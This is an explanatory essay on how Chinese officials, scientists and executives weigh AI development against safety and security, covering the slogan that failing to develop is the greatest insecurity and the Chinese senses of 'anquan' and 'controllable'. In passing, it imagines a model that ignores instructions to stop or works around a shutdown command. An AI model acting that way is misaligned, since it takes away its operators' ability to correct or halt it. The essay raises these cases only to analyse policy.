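# The view among Chinese AI leaders that not developing AI is the greatest insecurity

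## What "development", "security" and "control" mean in Chinese AI policy

Chinese companies build the most capable AI models outside the United States, and the Chinese government counts on AI for economic growth and national strength. The officials, scientists and executives who shape Chinese AI disagree about what it might do to the country. Some fear catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Others hold the development-first view, which is that China has more to fear from failing to develop AI than from developing it, so development should come before precaution. People in Communist Party circles express this view with a stock phrase that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

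Both halves of that phrase lose some of their meaning in English. "Development" (*fazhan*, 发展) can mean building AI or growing the whole economy, so a speaker who defends development may be defending much more than a research programme. "Security" is more ambiguous still, and so is "controllable", the word Chinese officials use to describe the kind of AI they want.

### One word for safety and security

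The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security from enemies or disorder, so English writers have to choose between the two. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) asked a question that the official English version renders as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" The Chinese sentence uses *anquan*, so the question can also be read as one about safety. "Security" suggests hackers, saboteurs or unrest, while "safety" suggests an algorithm that makes a bad medical or traffic decision with no enemy involved.

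Professional translators disagree about the word too. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar services, uses "security" in the English title that its Chinese drafters supplied. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) changed it to "safety" because they judged that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

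A single sentence can use *anquan* to mean both safety and security. The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), published in two languages by Foreign Languages Press, describes an approach "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security", and the Chinese text uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". Political security means the security of state power and the political system, above all the Party's hold on government. The white paper also applies *anquan* to twenty domains, including food, the deep sea and AI. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* AI may therefore mean that a model will not malfunction, or that a chatbot will not embarrass the Party.

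This broad meaning of *anquan* gives the development-first view a substantive basis. In the Chinese text of its white paper, the government concedes in a passage on threats to national security that China is still constrained by other countries (受制于人) in some key core technologies. The English version omits this admission. If vulnerability to foreign suppliers is itself a lack of *anquan*, a country that develops too slowly loses some security as well as some growth.

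### The formula of equal weight

Chinese officials' standard formula gives development and security equal weight. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2023, calls on all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese original, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has 发展和安全并重, where the last two characters mean "equal weight".

The formula is still in force. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, which guides Chinese policy, lists "Ensuring both development and security" among its core principles in the EUCLERA's English translation. Xi repeated the 2023 wording in Shanghai, where he said that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan*. The official English version of that line is "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development." English readers therefore see a commitment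 to safety, rather than the familiar balance between development and *anquan* that Chinese listeners heard.

Giving development and security equal weight does not settle what to do in a particular case. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its newest model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop. Holding the model back for six months would serve *anquan* in the sense of safety. It would also leave China further behind its American rivals, which would harm development and, on the white paper's broad definition, *anquan* as well. A manager who wanted to delay the model and one who wanted to release it could both cite the formula.

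The Five-Year Plan keeps economic development as the "central task", and the white paper puts political security first among the kinds of security. Neither ranking addresses the laboratory's problem of a model that resists its operators, since such a model may threaten neither growth nor the Party until something goes badly wrong. The white paper comes closest to acknowledging the difficulty when it says that a lack of development causes problems and that development causes at least as many new ones, but it goes no further.

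Chinese policy scholars tend to describe the balance between development and security as something a good administrator can achieve. In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), of a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the approach "two hands, both strong". He grants that innovation could outpace governance and that bad governance could stifle innovation. He proposes building security in from the design stage, varying the level of oversight when companies deploy their systems, and monitoring the systems once they are running. These procedures are sensible and would probably make conflicts rarer, but they don't settle what a regulator should give up when development and security still conflict.

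In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University read a set of Chinese policy documents from the period after ChatGPT's release. Arcesati found that security and development both reinforce and compete with each other. Creemers thought managing risk came first, particularly where the integrity of the regime is at stake.

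The Carnegie Endowment describes the priority as less settled, with Chinese leaders loosening rules to encourage growth when they believe the country is behind in technology and tightening them when they feel strong. In its clearest example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed rules in April 2023 that would have made developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Chinese leaders had just seen from ChatGPT how far their companies trailed, economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent the year before, and youth unemployment was rising toward 21.3 percent. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the regulator issued a much softer text in July. The state's economic planning agency signed it directly after the regulator, and the order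 of signatures reflects rank in the Chinese bureaucracy.

The softer rules were still burdensome. The regulator agreed to police content less strictly but did not stop policing it, so Creemers's ordering still held in a weaker form. Carnegie's cycle is also based on only a few periods since 2017, and its analysts expect it to predict less well from now on. Since early 2025, strong Chinese models and a weak economy have pulled policy in opposite directions.

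### Three meanings of "controllable"

"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) often follows *anquan* in official Chinese, as in Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI. It can refer to at least three different things.

One meaning is independence from foreign suppliers. The Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's translation, calls for the government to speed up work on an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem". Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), interprets this as AI inputs that do not depend on the United States. In the same forum, Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst, similarly reads the plan's "secure and reliable" products as a way to rely less on foreign ones. Control in this sense applies to the supply chain, so a chip can be controllable regardless of what the model running on it does.

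Another use is state supervision of content and users. One example is the 2025 standard for generative AI, which applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before collecting training data, a company must sample each source and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After training, at least 90 percent of the model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project (2025), notes that violations of "core socialist values", including content that undermines national unity, head that list. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month.

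Colville also tested three approved Chinese chatbots by asking them, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some and also praised government initiatives. One question makes a small test, but the answers fit the standard. CSET likewise concludes from a group of such standards that Chinese leaders worry about output the Party finds objectionable. CSET's own translators call the subject "safety", which fits that conclusion a little awkwardly. The standard does contain ordinary technical precautions, such as regular checks for hidden backdoors in a model, but much of the rest concerns what a chatbot may tell the public.

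The last meaning of "control" is that AI systems obey their operators. Warnings about controllability concern only this meaning. Researchers who study advanced AI use "controllability" to mean people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, including one more capable than they are. Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In line with this meaning, the 2023 Initiative calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi went further in 2026 and asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" to be constantly improved.

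Progress on one kind of control is poor evidence of progress on another. A model trained entirely on Chinese chips, with filtered data and a registered algorithm, would satisfy industrial planners and censors but might still work around a command to shut down. An American model that always obeyed its operators would satisfy neither the planners nor the censors. The skills do overlap somewhat, since a company that can reliably train a model to refuse political questions has learned something about making models obey.

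Officials switch between these meanings without saying so. In one paragraph of his Shanghai speech, Xi called for early-warning systems, human control of AI, and joint opposition to countries that overstretch "national security" in AI, a criticism that fits American limits on chip sales to China. Arcesati, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says the speech contains Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgment and power in a world full of AI. A government could pursue that aim without studying whether AI models will obey.

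There is better evidence that experts increasingly use "control" to mean AI's obedience to humans. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control in a government-backed risk framework, alongside the Party's usual attention to information content. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said on the regulator's website that the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

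### What a public statement can show

Even when a statement's meaning is clear, it may be unclear whether the speaker believes it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three prominent researchers, explains that experienced people in China avoid statements that conflict with Party guidelines, and that some repeat messages officials have asked them to promote. Experts have considerable room to speak on subjects where the top leaders have not yet settled on a view, and what they say on those subjects is some indication of what they think.

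Foreign readers sometimes suspect that Chinese talk of AI risk is a show for their benefit. Logogram answers that most of the statements it collected come from Chinese-language platforms, many of them from talks that were given to wholly Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. That is a good reply to this suspicion, but it does much less to rule out other motives. A scientist speaking at home may want to please officials, look farsighted or sell something. Zhang Bo, for example, a founder of the field in China who often warns about unreliable AI, is also chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

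Timing helps show whether a speaker is repeating official language. Zhang told a conference in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-wrote a paper on the dangers of human-level AI in 2021, so neither man was echoing Xi's 2026 speech. An executive who began to warn about loss of control in August 2026 might have been. Samm Sacks, who attended the Shanghai conference for DigiChina, describes officials and academics using careful language on stage, which companies then interpret and may gain by following. An executive who repeats the development-first phrase also gives only weak evidence of his own view, since the phrase is approved language and he risks nothing by using it. Silence is even harder to interpret, because a person who disagrees with current policy has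 good reason to say nothing.

Xi's own beliefs matter less here than what he wants officials and foreign governments to do. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links Xi's new attention to safety to Chinese models nearing the frontier, where a country that hopes to lead has to engage with risks that others take seriously. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

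Spending is more reliable evidence of a commitment to safety than speeches are. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says safety should advance as fast as capability, and his laboratory has one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he was arguing that one should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear, meaning that safety should be improved without limiting capability. By Logogram's account, his academy has produced little safety research.

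## What the slogan says and who has said it

A Chinese laboratory can use the formula of equal weight to justify either delaying a troublesome model or releasing it. The development-first slogan favours release because it ranks failing to develop as the greatest danger. The Chinese wording is 不发展是最大的不安全 (*bu fazhan shi zuida de bu anquan*), literally "not developing is the greatest un-*anquan*". Some speakers put the particle 才 (*cai*) before the verb, which implies that the real danger is failing to develop, not whatever the listener had in mind.

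### The wording

English versions usually add a noun such as "threat" or "risk" that is not in the Chinese. This makes a lack of development a cause of insecurity, whereas in the Chinese it is itself the worst form of insecurity.

This helps explain how an official can repeat the slogan without breaking with policy. According to People's Daily (2025), the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, declared in August 2025 that security must never be sacrificed for development. Anyone who counts a lack of development as insecurity can accept that rule and still repeat the slogan, despite the apparent conflict, by arguing that stopping would sacrifice security too.

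The slogan is also only a comparison. People who call failing to develop AI the greatest insecurity accept that there are others, and loss of control over AI could be a large one. They can use the slogan without believing that AI is safe or that catastrophe is unlikely.

Chinese economists use much the same words about the whole economy. Zhang Ming, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a conference in November 2024 that for a large developing country "development is the greatest security", as translated in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. He was criticizing "pan-securitization", the habit of turning every policy question into a security question. He then asked for "positive interaction" between development and security, an official phrase, so he evidently saw no conflict between it and the slogan.

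Jie Dalei, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that development and security depend on each other but also conflict. Development funds security, and a country without basic security can't develop. But the two compete for limited resources, as in the choice between guns and butter, and the spare capacity that makes an economy resilient also makes it less efficient, so governments have to balance them. The slogan relies on the mutual dependence and leaves out the conflict. Jie adds that rising powers alarm other countries, which may then try to contain them, and that their own idea of what they need to be secure keeps growing, so a country could develop very successfully and feel less secure than before.

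### Zhou Hongyi and Robin Li

It is unclear who coined the sentence. The earliest dated use about AI by a named speaker appears to be a 30 March 2023 post on the Chinese social media platform Weibo by Zhou Hongyi, the founder and chairman of the cybersecurity company 360. He was responding to the pause letter. Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) quotes him as believing that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry*, a China Daily report from the same day, paraphrases him as saying that not developing "these models" would be the biggest risk to security.

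Both reports are in English, and neither gives Zhou's original Chinese. Judging from the translations, he probably used the stock sentence or something close to it. The two versions also differ on what China has to develop. "Development" on its own could mean the whole economy, while "these models" means systems like GPT-4. Zhou's reasons fit the narrower meaning better, since he argued that large models would start an industrial revolution and make countries more competitive.

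He seems to have repeated the claim later. *10 AI Stocks Making Big Moves Today*, an undated article on the investment site Insider Monkey, attributes to him the view that the biggest security risk in AI is falling behind. The article calls Joe Biden a former president, so it dates from 2025 or later. It is weak evidence for his exact words.

The closest well-documented statement by another executive came from Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* paraphrases him as saying that the greatest danger for humanity is stagnation and the absence of progress, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. The article opens with his prediction that large models would create new jobs without reducing opportunities.

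Li was talking about a danger to humanity, and Zhou about a danger to China. If American companies kept inventing while Chinese companies stood still, Zhou's remark would give reason for alarm but Li's would not, because humanity as a whole would not have stagnated. Jin Xianmin, a quantum communication researcher at Shanghai Jiaotong University, had already made a similar point to Li's in March, when he told Global Times that human civilisation should be able to move forward, which an American opponent of the pause letter could also have said.

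Li may also have been thinking of regulators at home. The internet regulator's draft rules of April 2023 were still pending when he spoke, and Baidu was among the companies that lobbied against them. A warning about stagnation would have suited that lobbying regardless of his views on catastrophic risk.

### Four separate claims

Speakers who put development first often add that catastrophe is remote, that the fear of it is Western, or that Americans promote that fear to hold China back. These are separate claims, and different evidence bears on each.

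| Claim | Subject | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling behind is the greater danger | The relative size of two possible losses | Signs that uncontrolled AI would cost China more than second place would |
| Catastrophe is too distant to plan for | When dangerous AI will arrive, and how long preparation takes | Models that already resist their operators, or safety work that needs decades |
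| The warnings are a Western story | Where the fear comes from | Chinese researchers who reach the same fear from their own work |
| The warnings are a tactic against China | The motives of the people who warn | Warnings that cost the speaker's own country or company as much as China |

Someone can think falling behind is the greatest danger and still expect AI to cause a catastrophe soon, and Zhou came close to this position in early 2023. *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported his prediction that ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened the human race. *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause* (Jiang) reported that in the Weibo post five weeks later, he forecast that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might evolve into a new species. He added that nobody had a definitive answer to the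 security problems this would bring, but he still wanted China to build such models.

Zhou also wrote in that post that it was too early to worry. This seems inconsistent with his forecast of a new species, unless he meant that Chinese companies, which he put two years behind GPT-4, had no need to worry yet. Someone else might want China to hurry because they believe that catastrophe is near and that a country without advanced AI of its own could neither understand nor resist a dangerous foreign system.

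Some people may think catastrophe is remote without thinking it urgent to catch up. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* reports that Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people exaggerate isolated successes in AI and promise too much. If he is right, AI is less likely to escape human control in the near future, but a country also loses less by falling behind, so it has less reason to race. An executive who calls AI a new industrial revolution can't consistently use these doubts to dismiss the danger.

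The claim that the warnings are Western is about their origin, and a fear that starts in one country can be justified everywhere. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, thought the idea through for himself despite its Western roots. In 2015 he published an article on a machine "superbrain" that might match or surpass the human brain, and wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". According to Logogram, he ended it with a line by the English mathematician Alan Turing, which he translated into Classical Chinese. Someone could also regard doomsday stories as a Western taste and have no opinion on whether China should race.

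The charge that warnings about AI are a tactic concerns motive, and people sometimes use true warnings for selfish ends. Zhang Ming made a similar charge in his economic speech when he said that whenever China concentrates on development, Washington may deliberately create geopolitical tension to draw China's attention to security. He compared this to the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme of the Cold War. Yet he granted that security issues are important, and he warned his audience against assuming that all developed countries want to contain China. An official could likewise suspect the people who issue warnings about AI and still take the danger seriously.

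The claim that American fear of AI is a tactic also fits poorly with the claim that it comes from Western stories. If Americans fear AI because of their novels and films, most of them are presumably sincere, whereas a tactic requires somebody to be using the fear for advantage. Both could be true if the American government exploits its citizens' sincere fears, but that is an additional claim and needs its own evidence. According to reports of his March 2023 post, Zhou made neither accusation and said only that a pause would not hinder China's own models.

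### The view that safety and development must advance together

Many Chinese scientists and officials say that safety and development must advance together, a position that differs from all four claims. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory calls his version the AI-45° Law, because equal gains in safety and capability would form a 45-degree line on a graph.

The 45-degree line is a rule about the relative speed of safety and capability work. It doesn't include an estimate of which danger is larger, a date for catastrophe or a theory about the people who warn of it. Someone could accept the rule and also believe that falling behind would be a disaster for China. The rule conflicts with the slogan only when safety work can't keep up. A strict reading then requires capability work to wait, while the slogan supports continuing. Zhou Bowen often says that safety work lags behind capability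 work, so a strict reading of his rule would already require Chinese laboratories to slow down.

Supporters of advancing together rarely put it so sharply. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023), published by a Chinese institute for AI ethics, argues that controlling AI's risks is meant to ensure its "steady and healthy development", not to hinder it. It also places the pause letter in this tradition, as a search for a steadier path. That reading is generous, since the letter asked laboratories to stop for six months, and it shows how the language of advancing together can obscure a real disagreement about speed.

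Some people in China put safety first. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a People's Daily commentator in an interview that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. State media thus published a view that is almost the reverse of the slogan.

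Senior leaders have also described the race itself as a danger. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang at the World Economic Forum in 2025. He warned that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. Ding was offering to work through the United Nations and did not propose that China slow down by itself, but the danger he described is missing from the slogan.

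### Zhou Hongyi's case for regulation

Zhou Hongyi has the best claim of any named person to the slogan, and he also asks the state to regulate AI security. In March 2024 he submitted a proposal to the annual session of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body to which he belongs. He wanted China to draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models against them, to prevent misuse and exploitation. The dangers he named included deepfake fraud and the sabotage of political and national security systems. Around the same time he told a newspaper that Chinese companies had to keep catching up in general-purpose models and adapt them to manufacturing. 360's own web forum, which reprinted the coverage, also includes the argument that early work on security would help China avoid restrictions in future international competition.

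These requests are compatible because the rules Zhou wants would not slow the technology much. Standards against misuse don't limit how capable a model may become or require anyone to stop training. When a rule might hold models back, he opposes it. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports his view that developing large models is vital and that regulators should tolerate a moderate amount of "hallucination", the confident false statements that models sometimes produce. He also said companies should have a chance to correct ordinary mistakes themselves. He puts development first when it conflicts with safety, so he does not belong with those who want the two to advance together. However, the conflict in this case was small, and it is a poor guide to what he would want if a model resisted its operators.

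His estimate of China's lag has changed more than his advice. In March 2023 he put it at two years. Jiemian, a Chinese news site, reported that he later withdrew that figure because Chinese models were catching up with GPT-4 far faster than he had expected. In March 2024, after OpenAI had shown its video generator Sora, he told China Daily (2024) that China could close the gap in one to two years. He wanted China to keep developing AI throughout, so his ranking of the dangers does not seem to depend on how large he thinks the gap is.

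Zhou's business benefits from both halves of his position. A company that had to pass a security evaluation would need the kind of product 360 sells. In an interview with China Daily, he argued that traditional security could not cope with AI-assisted attacks and that only AI could counter them. The same day, he announced that customers who bought 360's standard products would get the company's security model free. By June 2026, the company claimed to have an AI bug-finder better than Mythos, a model from the American laboratory Anthropic, according to the headline of VUB's *Chinese cybersecurity vendor Qihoo 360 claims it's built an AI bug-finder* (2026).

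In the 2023 post, Zhou presented the slogan as a view he held despite being in the security business, but he had very little to lose by endorsing it. China Daily's *360 Security Group founder* reports that he predicted in Tianjin that every Chinese city and government department would have its own large model. Each of those models would need protection. This doesn't make him wrong or insincere, but his endorsement is weaker evidence than the same words would be from someone who stood to lose by them.

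### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter in 2023 and said two years later that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield. His record doesn't show that he switched to the development-first view. He has not ranked falling behind as a greater danger than catastrophe, and his signature suggests that he doesn't see warnings about AI as a foreign tactic.

He also thinks catastrophe is worth planning for, even though he has generally not expected human-level AI until around 2045. In 2021, he and six colleagues wrote a paper on countermeasures. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to what they called the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled in places, especially about what "consciousness" means.

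It is harder to tell whether Huang changed his mind about pausing. In the same 2025 interview, he credited the pause letter for the fact that GPT-5 had not yet appeared. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime, but the claim suggests that Huang doesn't regret signing the letter. He may think that a short pause was right in 2023 and that better defences are the right policy in general. Logogram suggests a similar way to reconcile the two positions, observing that a six-month pause interrupts the sharpening of the spear without blunting it.

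Huang used the image of a spear and shield to deny that safety and capability conflict, but the Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun* (矛盾), combines the characters for those two objects. The word comes from an ancient story about a merchant who boasts that his spear can pierce anything and that nothing can pierce his shield. The two boasts can't both be true. A shield also protects its owner from someone else's spear, so the image suits deepfakes and cyberattacks, where one party defends against another. It suits loss of control much less well, because there the danger comes from the owner's own system.

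Huang has elsewhere called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. That puts him closest to the people who want the two to advance together.

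## The argument that falling behind is the greater danger

The slogan doesn't explain why falling behind is the greater danger, but Chinese officials and scholars have given reasons, mostly one at a time. Their combined argument is that AI determines how strong a country's economy and armed forces are, and that a country that lags is exposed to the countries that lead. Only a country with advanced AI of its own can defend itself against other countries' AI or help write the rules for it. Slowing down is therefore more dangerous for China than carrying on.

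Few people who defend these premises state the conclusion in terms as blunt as the slogan's, and several of them also want strict controls on AI.

### AI and national strength

At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi Jinping called faster AI development "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition (translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI*). Jamestown Foundation (2025) counts this among the first times China's top leaders openly treated AI as a lever of national power. At another session in April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on" and "win superiority in the field of AI" (CSET translation).

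Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, explains the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence: The Application and Governance of a Strategic Technology*, an essay he wrote after ChatGPT's release. He starts with a remark by Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that only nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and AI are truly strategic technologies. Lu thinks AI qualifies because it is as widely useful as the steam engine, it is changing how armies fight, and a country's level of AI development has become a key measure of its strength. He adds that commercial and military uses reinforce each other, because companies improve the technology for their customers, armed forces adopt it, and military demand attracts more investment.

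The economic side of the premise is now part of official planning. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces how Chinese planners went from treating AI as a support for the digital economy to treating it as a central driver of modernisation. The government wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

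These plans are better evidence for using AI widely than for racing to build the most capable models. Kong and Li judge that China's strongest position is in applications, such as factory inspection and driverless taxis. A year-old model can inspect factory parts well. Lu's comparison with the steam engine also supports wide use more than racing, since several countries that did not invent the engine grew rich and powerful by using it. Some Chinese scientists also doubt that AI will bring economic gains as fast as its promoters promise.

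### The backward get beaten

The claim about exposure draws on an older maxim, 落后就要挨打 (*luohou jiu yao aida*), "the backward get beaten". Chinese people learn it as the lesson of the century that began with the First Opium War, when foreign powers with better weapons repeatedly defeated the Qing empire. Stalin used nearly the same words in 1931 to argue against slowing Soviet industrialisation.

Lu doesn't quote the maxim, but he applies its reasoning to AI. He writes that history shows a great power must always stay in the first rank of technology. He expects AI to punish laggards more than most technologies do, through a "Matthew effect", in which those who have much receive more. A leader uses its advantage to win markets, then uses the money and data it earns there to improve its models, while latecomers face growing obstacles. Lu also describes a shift from warfare built on information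 networks to warfare built on AI, with decision aids, drone swarms and weapons that choose their own targets. Sixth Tone's *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution* had made a similar connection in 2017, the week after AlphaGo beat China's top Go player for the second time. It predicted both new military threats and openings for China to cooperate with other countries.

Chinese leaders worry about relying on other countries as well as trailing them. CNAS, a research institute in Washington, found in 2019 that Xi and others wanted to reduce China's "vulnerable dependence" on imported technology. Senior officials heard in a lecture, published in DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, that avoiding a gap in AI was of great strategic importance to making China a scientific and technological power.

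Yao Xu of Fudan University agrees that gaps in AI tend to last. In *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), he calls the AI divide harder to reverse than earlier digital divides and warns that it may lead to new forms of monopoly and predation. But he is describing poor countries that lack data centres, trained engineers and reliable electricity, all of which China has.

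The maxim also fits China's present position badly. The Qing empire had no industry of its own when it faced industrial powers, whereas China now has nuclear weapons and the world's second-strongest AI companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that a new Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out long tasks by itself. If Lu's Matthew effect were as strong as he suggests, Chinese companies should have found it harder to catch up each year, especially with limited access to American chips. Instead, the gap has narrowed. This doesn't prove that a short lag is harmless, because much can happen in the months when only one country has a dangerous new capability.

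### Who gets to write the rules

Lu expects countries to compete for influence over international AI rules to protect their own interests. Yao describes such contests as depending on each country's actual capabilities. Xi adds a moral argument about the countries that might be left out. In Shanghai, he called for helping developing countries so as to prevent "new historical injustice in AI", as quoted in Science and Technology Daily's *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* (2026).

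A subtler version of the argument concerns what people read. *A Reshaped World?*, by scholars at Huaqiao University in south-eastern China, divides power into technical, institutional and "discursive" kinds. Whoever sets a chatbot's algorithms and preferences holds discursive power, because those settings shape the answers millions of people receive. On this account, if China lacked good models, its citizens, or those of friendly countries, might learn about the world from American ones. This danger is mainly to political security and has little to do with whether anyone can control a very capable system.

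Yao's own interview contains a counterexample to the premise about rules. The European Union's data protection law influenced most later privacy rules in other countries, although Europe did not lead in digital technology. Yao thinks the law succeeded because it came first and held the moral high ground. He doubts that Europe can repeat this with AI, because other governments have watched it fall behind and regret some of its rules. Even so, a country may be able to shape rules by acting early and credibly, and a large market probably helps.

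Yao and Lu still consider safety necessary. Yao says that "no country will declare that it does not want AI development", but he also argues that clear regulation encourages innovation. Lu lists several dangers, including humans losing control of AI, and argues that people should respond by understanding AI faster and governing it better instead of halting it.

### An illustrative calculation

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion depends on how large the two dangers are and how much China's speed changes each one. A simple calculation shows what someone has to believe to prefer speed. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

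Let *q* be the added chance that China falls behind if it slows down, and *F* the loss from falling behind. Let *d* be the added chance of catastrophe if China does not slow down, and *C* the loss from catastrophe. On average, slowing down costs *q* × *F* and going fast costs *d* × *C*. Going fast is therefore better if

*q* × *F* > *d* × *C*

Suppose that *q* is 0.5, *F* is 20 and *C* is 1,000, which makes catastrophe fifty times as bad as falling behind. The expected loss from slowing down is then 0.5 × 20 = 10. The expected loss from going fast is 1,000 × *d*, so the two are equal when *d* is 0.01, or 1 percent. Someone should therefore want China to go fast if they think racing adds less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and to slow down if they think it adds more.

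The result depends heavily on the inputs. If falling behind is five times worse than assumed (*F* = 100), the break-even rises to 5 percent. If catastrophe means human extinction (*C* = 10,000), it drops to 0.1 percent. A supporter of the slogan can accept that catastrophe would be far worse than falling behind, provided that catastrophe is unlikely enough or that China's restraint would do little to prevent it.

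That last possibility strengthens the case for speed more than optimism about the technology does. *d* includes only the risk that China could remove by slowing down. If Chinese laboratories stopped and American ones continued, an American system could still escape control and harm everyone, including the Chinese. An official in Beijing could therefore believe that frontier AI is very dangerous and still put *d* close to zero.

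The two losses are also less separate than the formula suggests. *F* is large only if the leading country can control its AI well enough to use it against China. If nobody can control such systems, a victory by either country would bring *C*, and an American victory would not bring *F*.

Now suppose the United States agrees to slow down too. China would fall behind only if the Americans cheated, so *q* becomes the chance of cheating multiplied by the original 0.5. Without inspection, China might put the chance of cheating at 60 percent, which gives a *q* of 0.3. Good verification might cut that chance to 10 percent, which gives a *q* of 0.05. The table keeps *F* at 20 and *C* at 1,000 and sets *d* at 0.5 percent, so the expected loss from going fast is 5 in every row.

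| Situation | *q* | Cost of slowing (*q* × *F*) | Break-even *d* | Better choice if *d* is 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China slows alone | 0.5 | 10 | 1 percent | Go fast |
| Both agree to slow, without verification | 0.3 | 6 | 0.6 percent | Go fast |
| Both slow, with verification | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 percent | Slow down |

The answer changes even though China's opinion of the technology stays the same. The case for a joint slowdown is stronger than the table shows, because *d* should rise when American laboratories also stop, since China's participation then removes more of the danger. So a person can consistently reject a slowdown by China alone and support a verified one by both countries. Trust would have the same effect as inspection in this calculation, but American limits on chip sales have left Beijing with little trust in the United States.

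MIRI records that Xi and Joe Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement rules out one use of AI but doesn't limit the pace of development, so it is weak evidence that the two governments could agree to slow down.

### Mythos and the fear of exposure

Anthropic's Mythos model gave China a concrete example of a rival with a capability it lacked. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and described how it had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Anthropic did not release the model to the general public, but shared a limited version with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. No Chinese companies took part. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says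 it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version to all foreign nationals.

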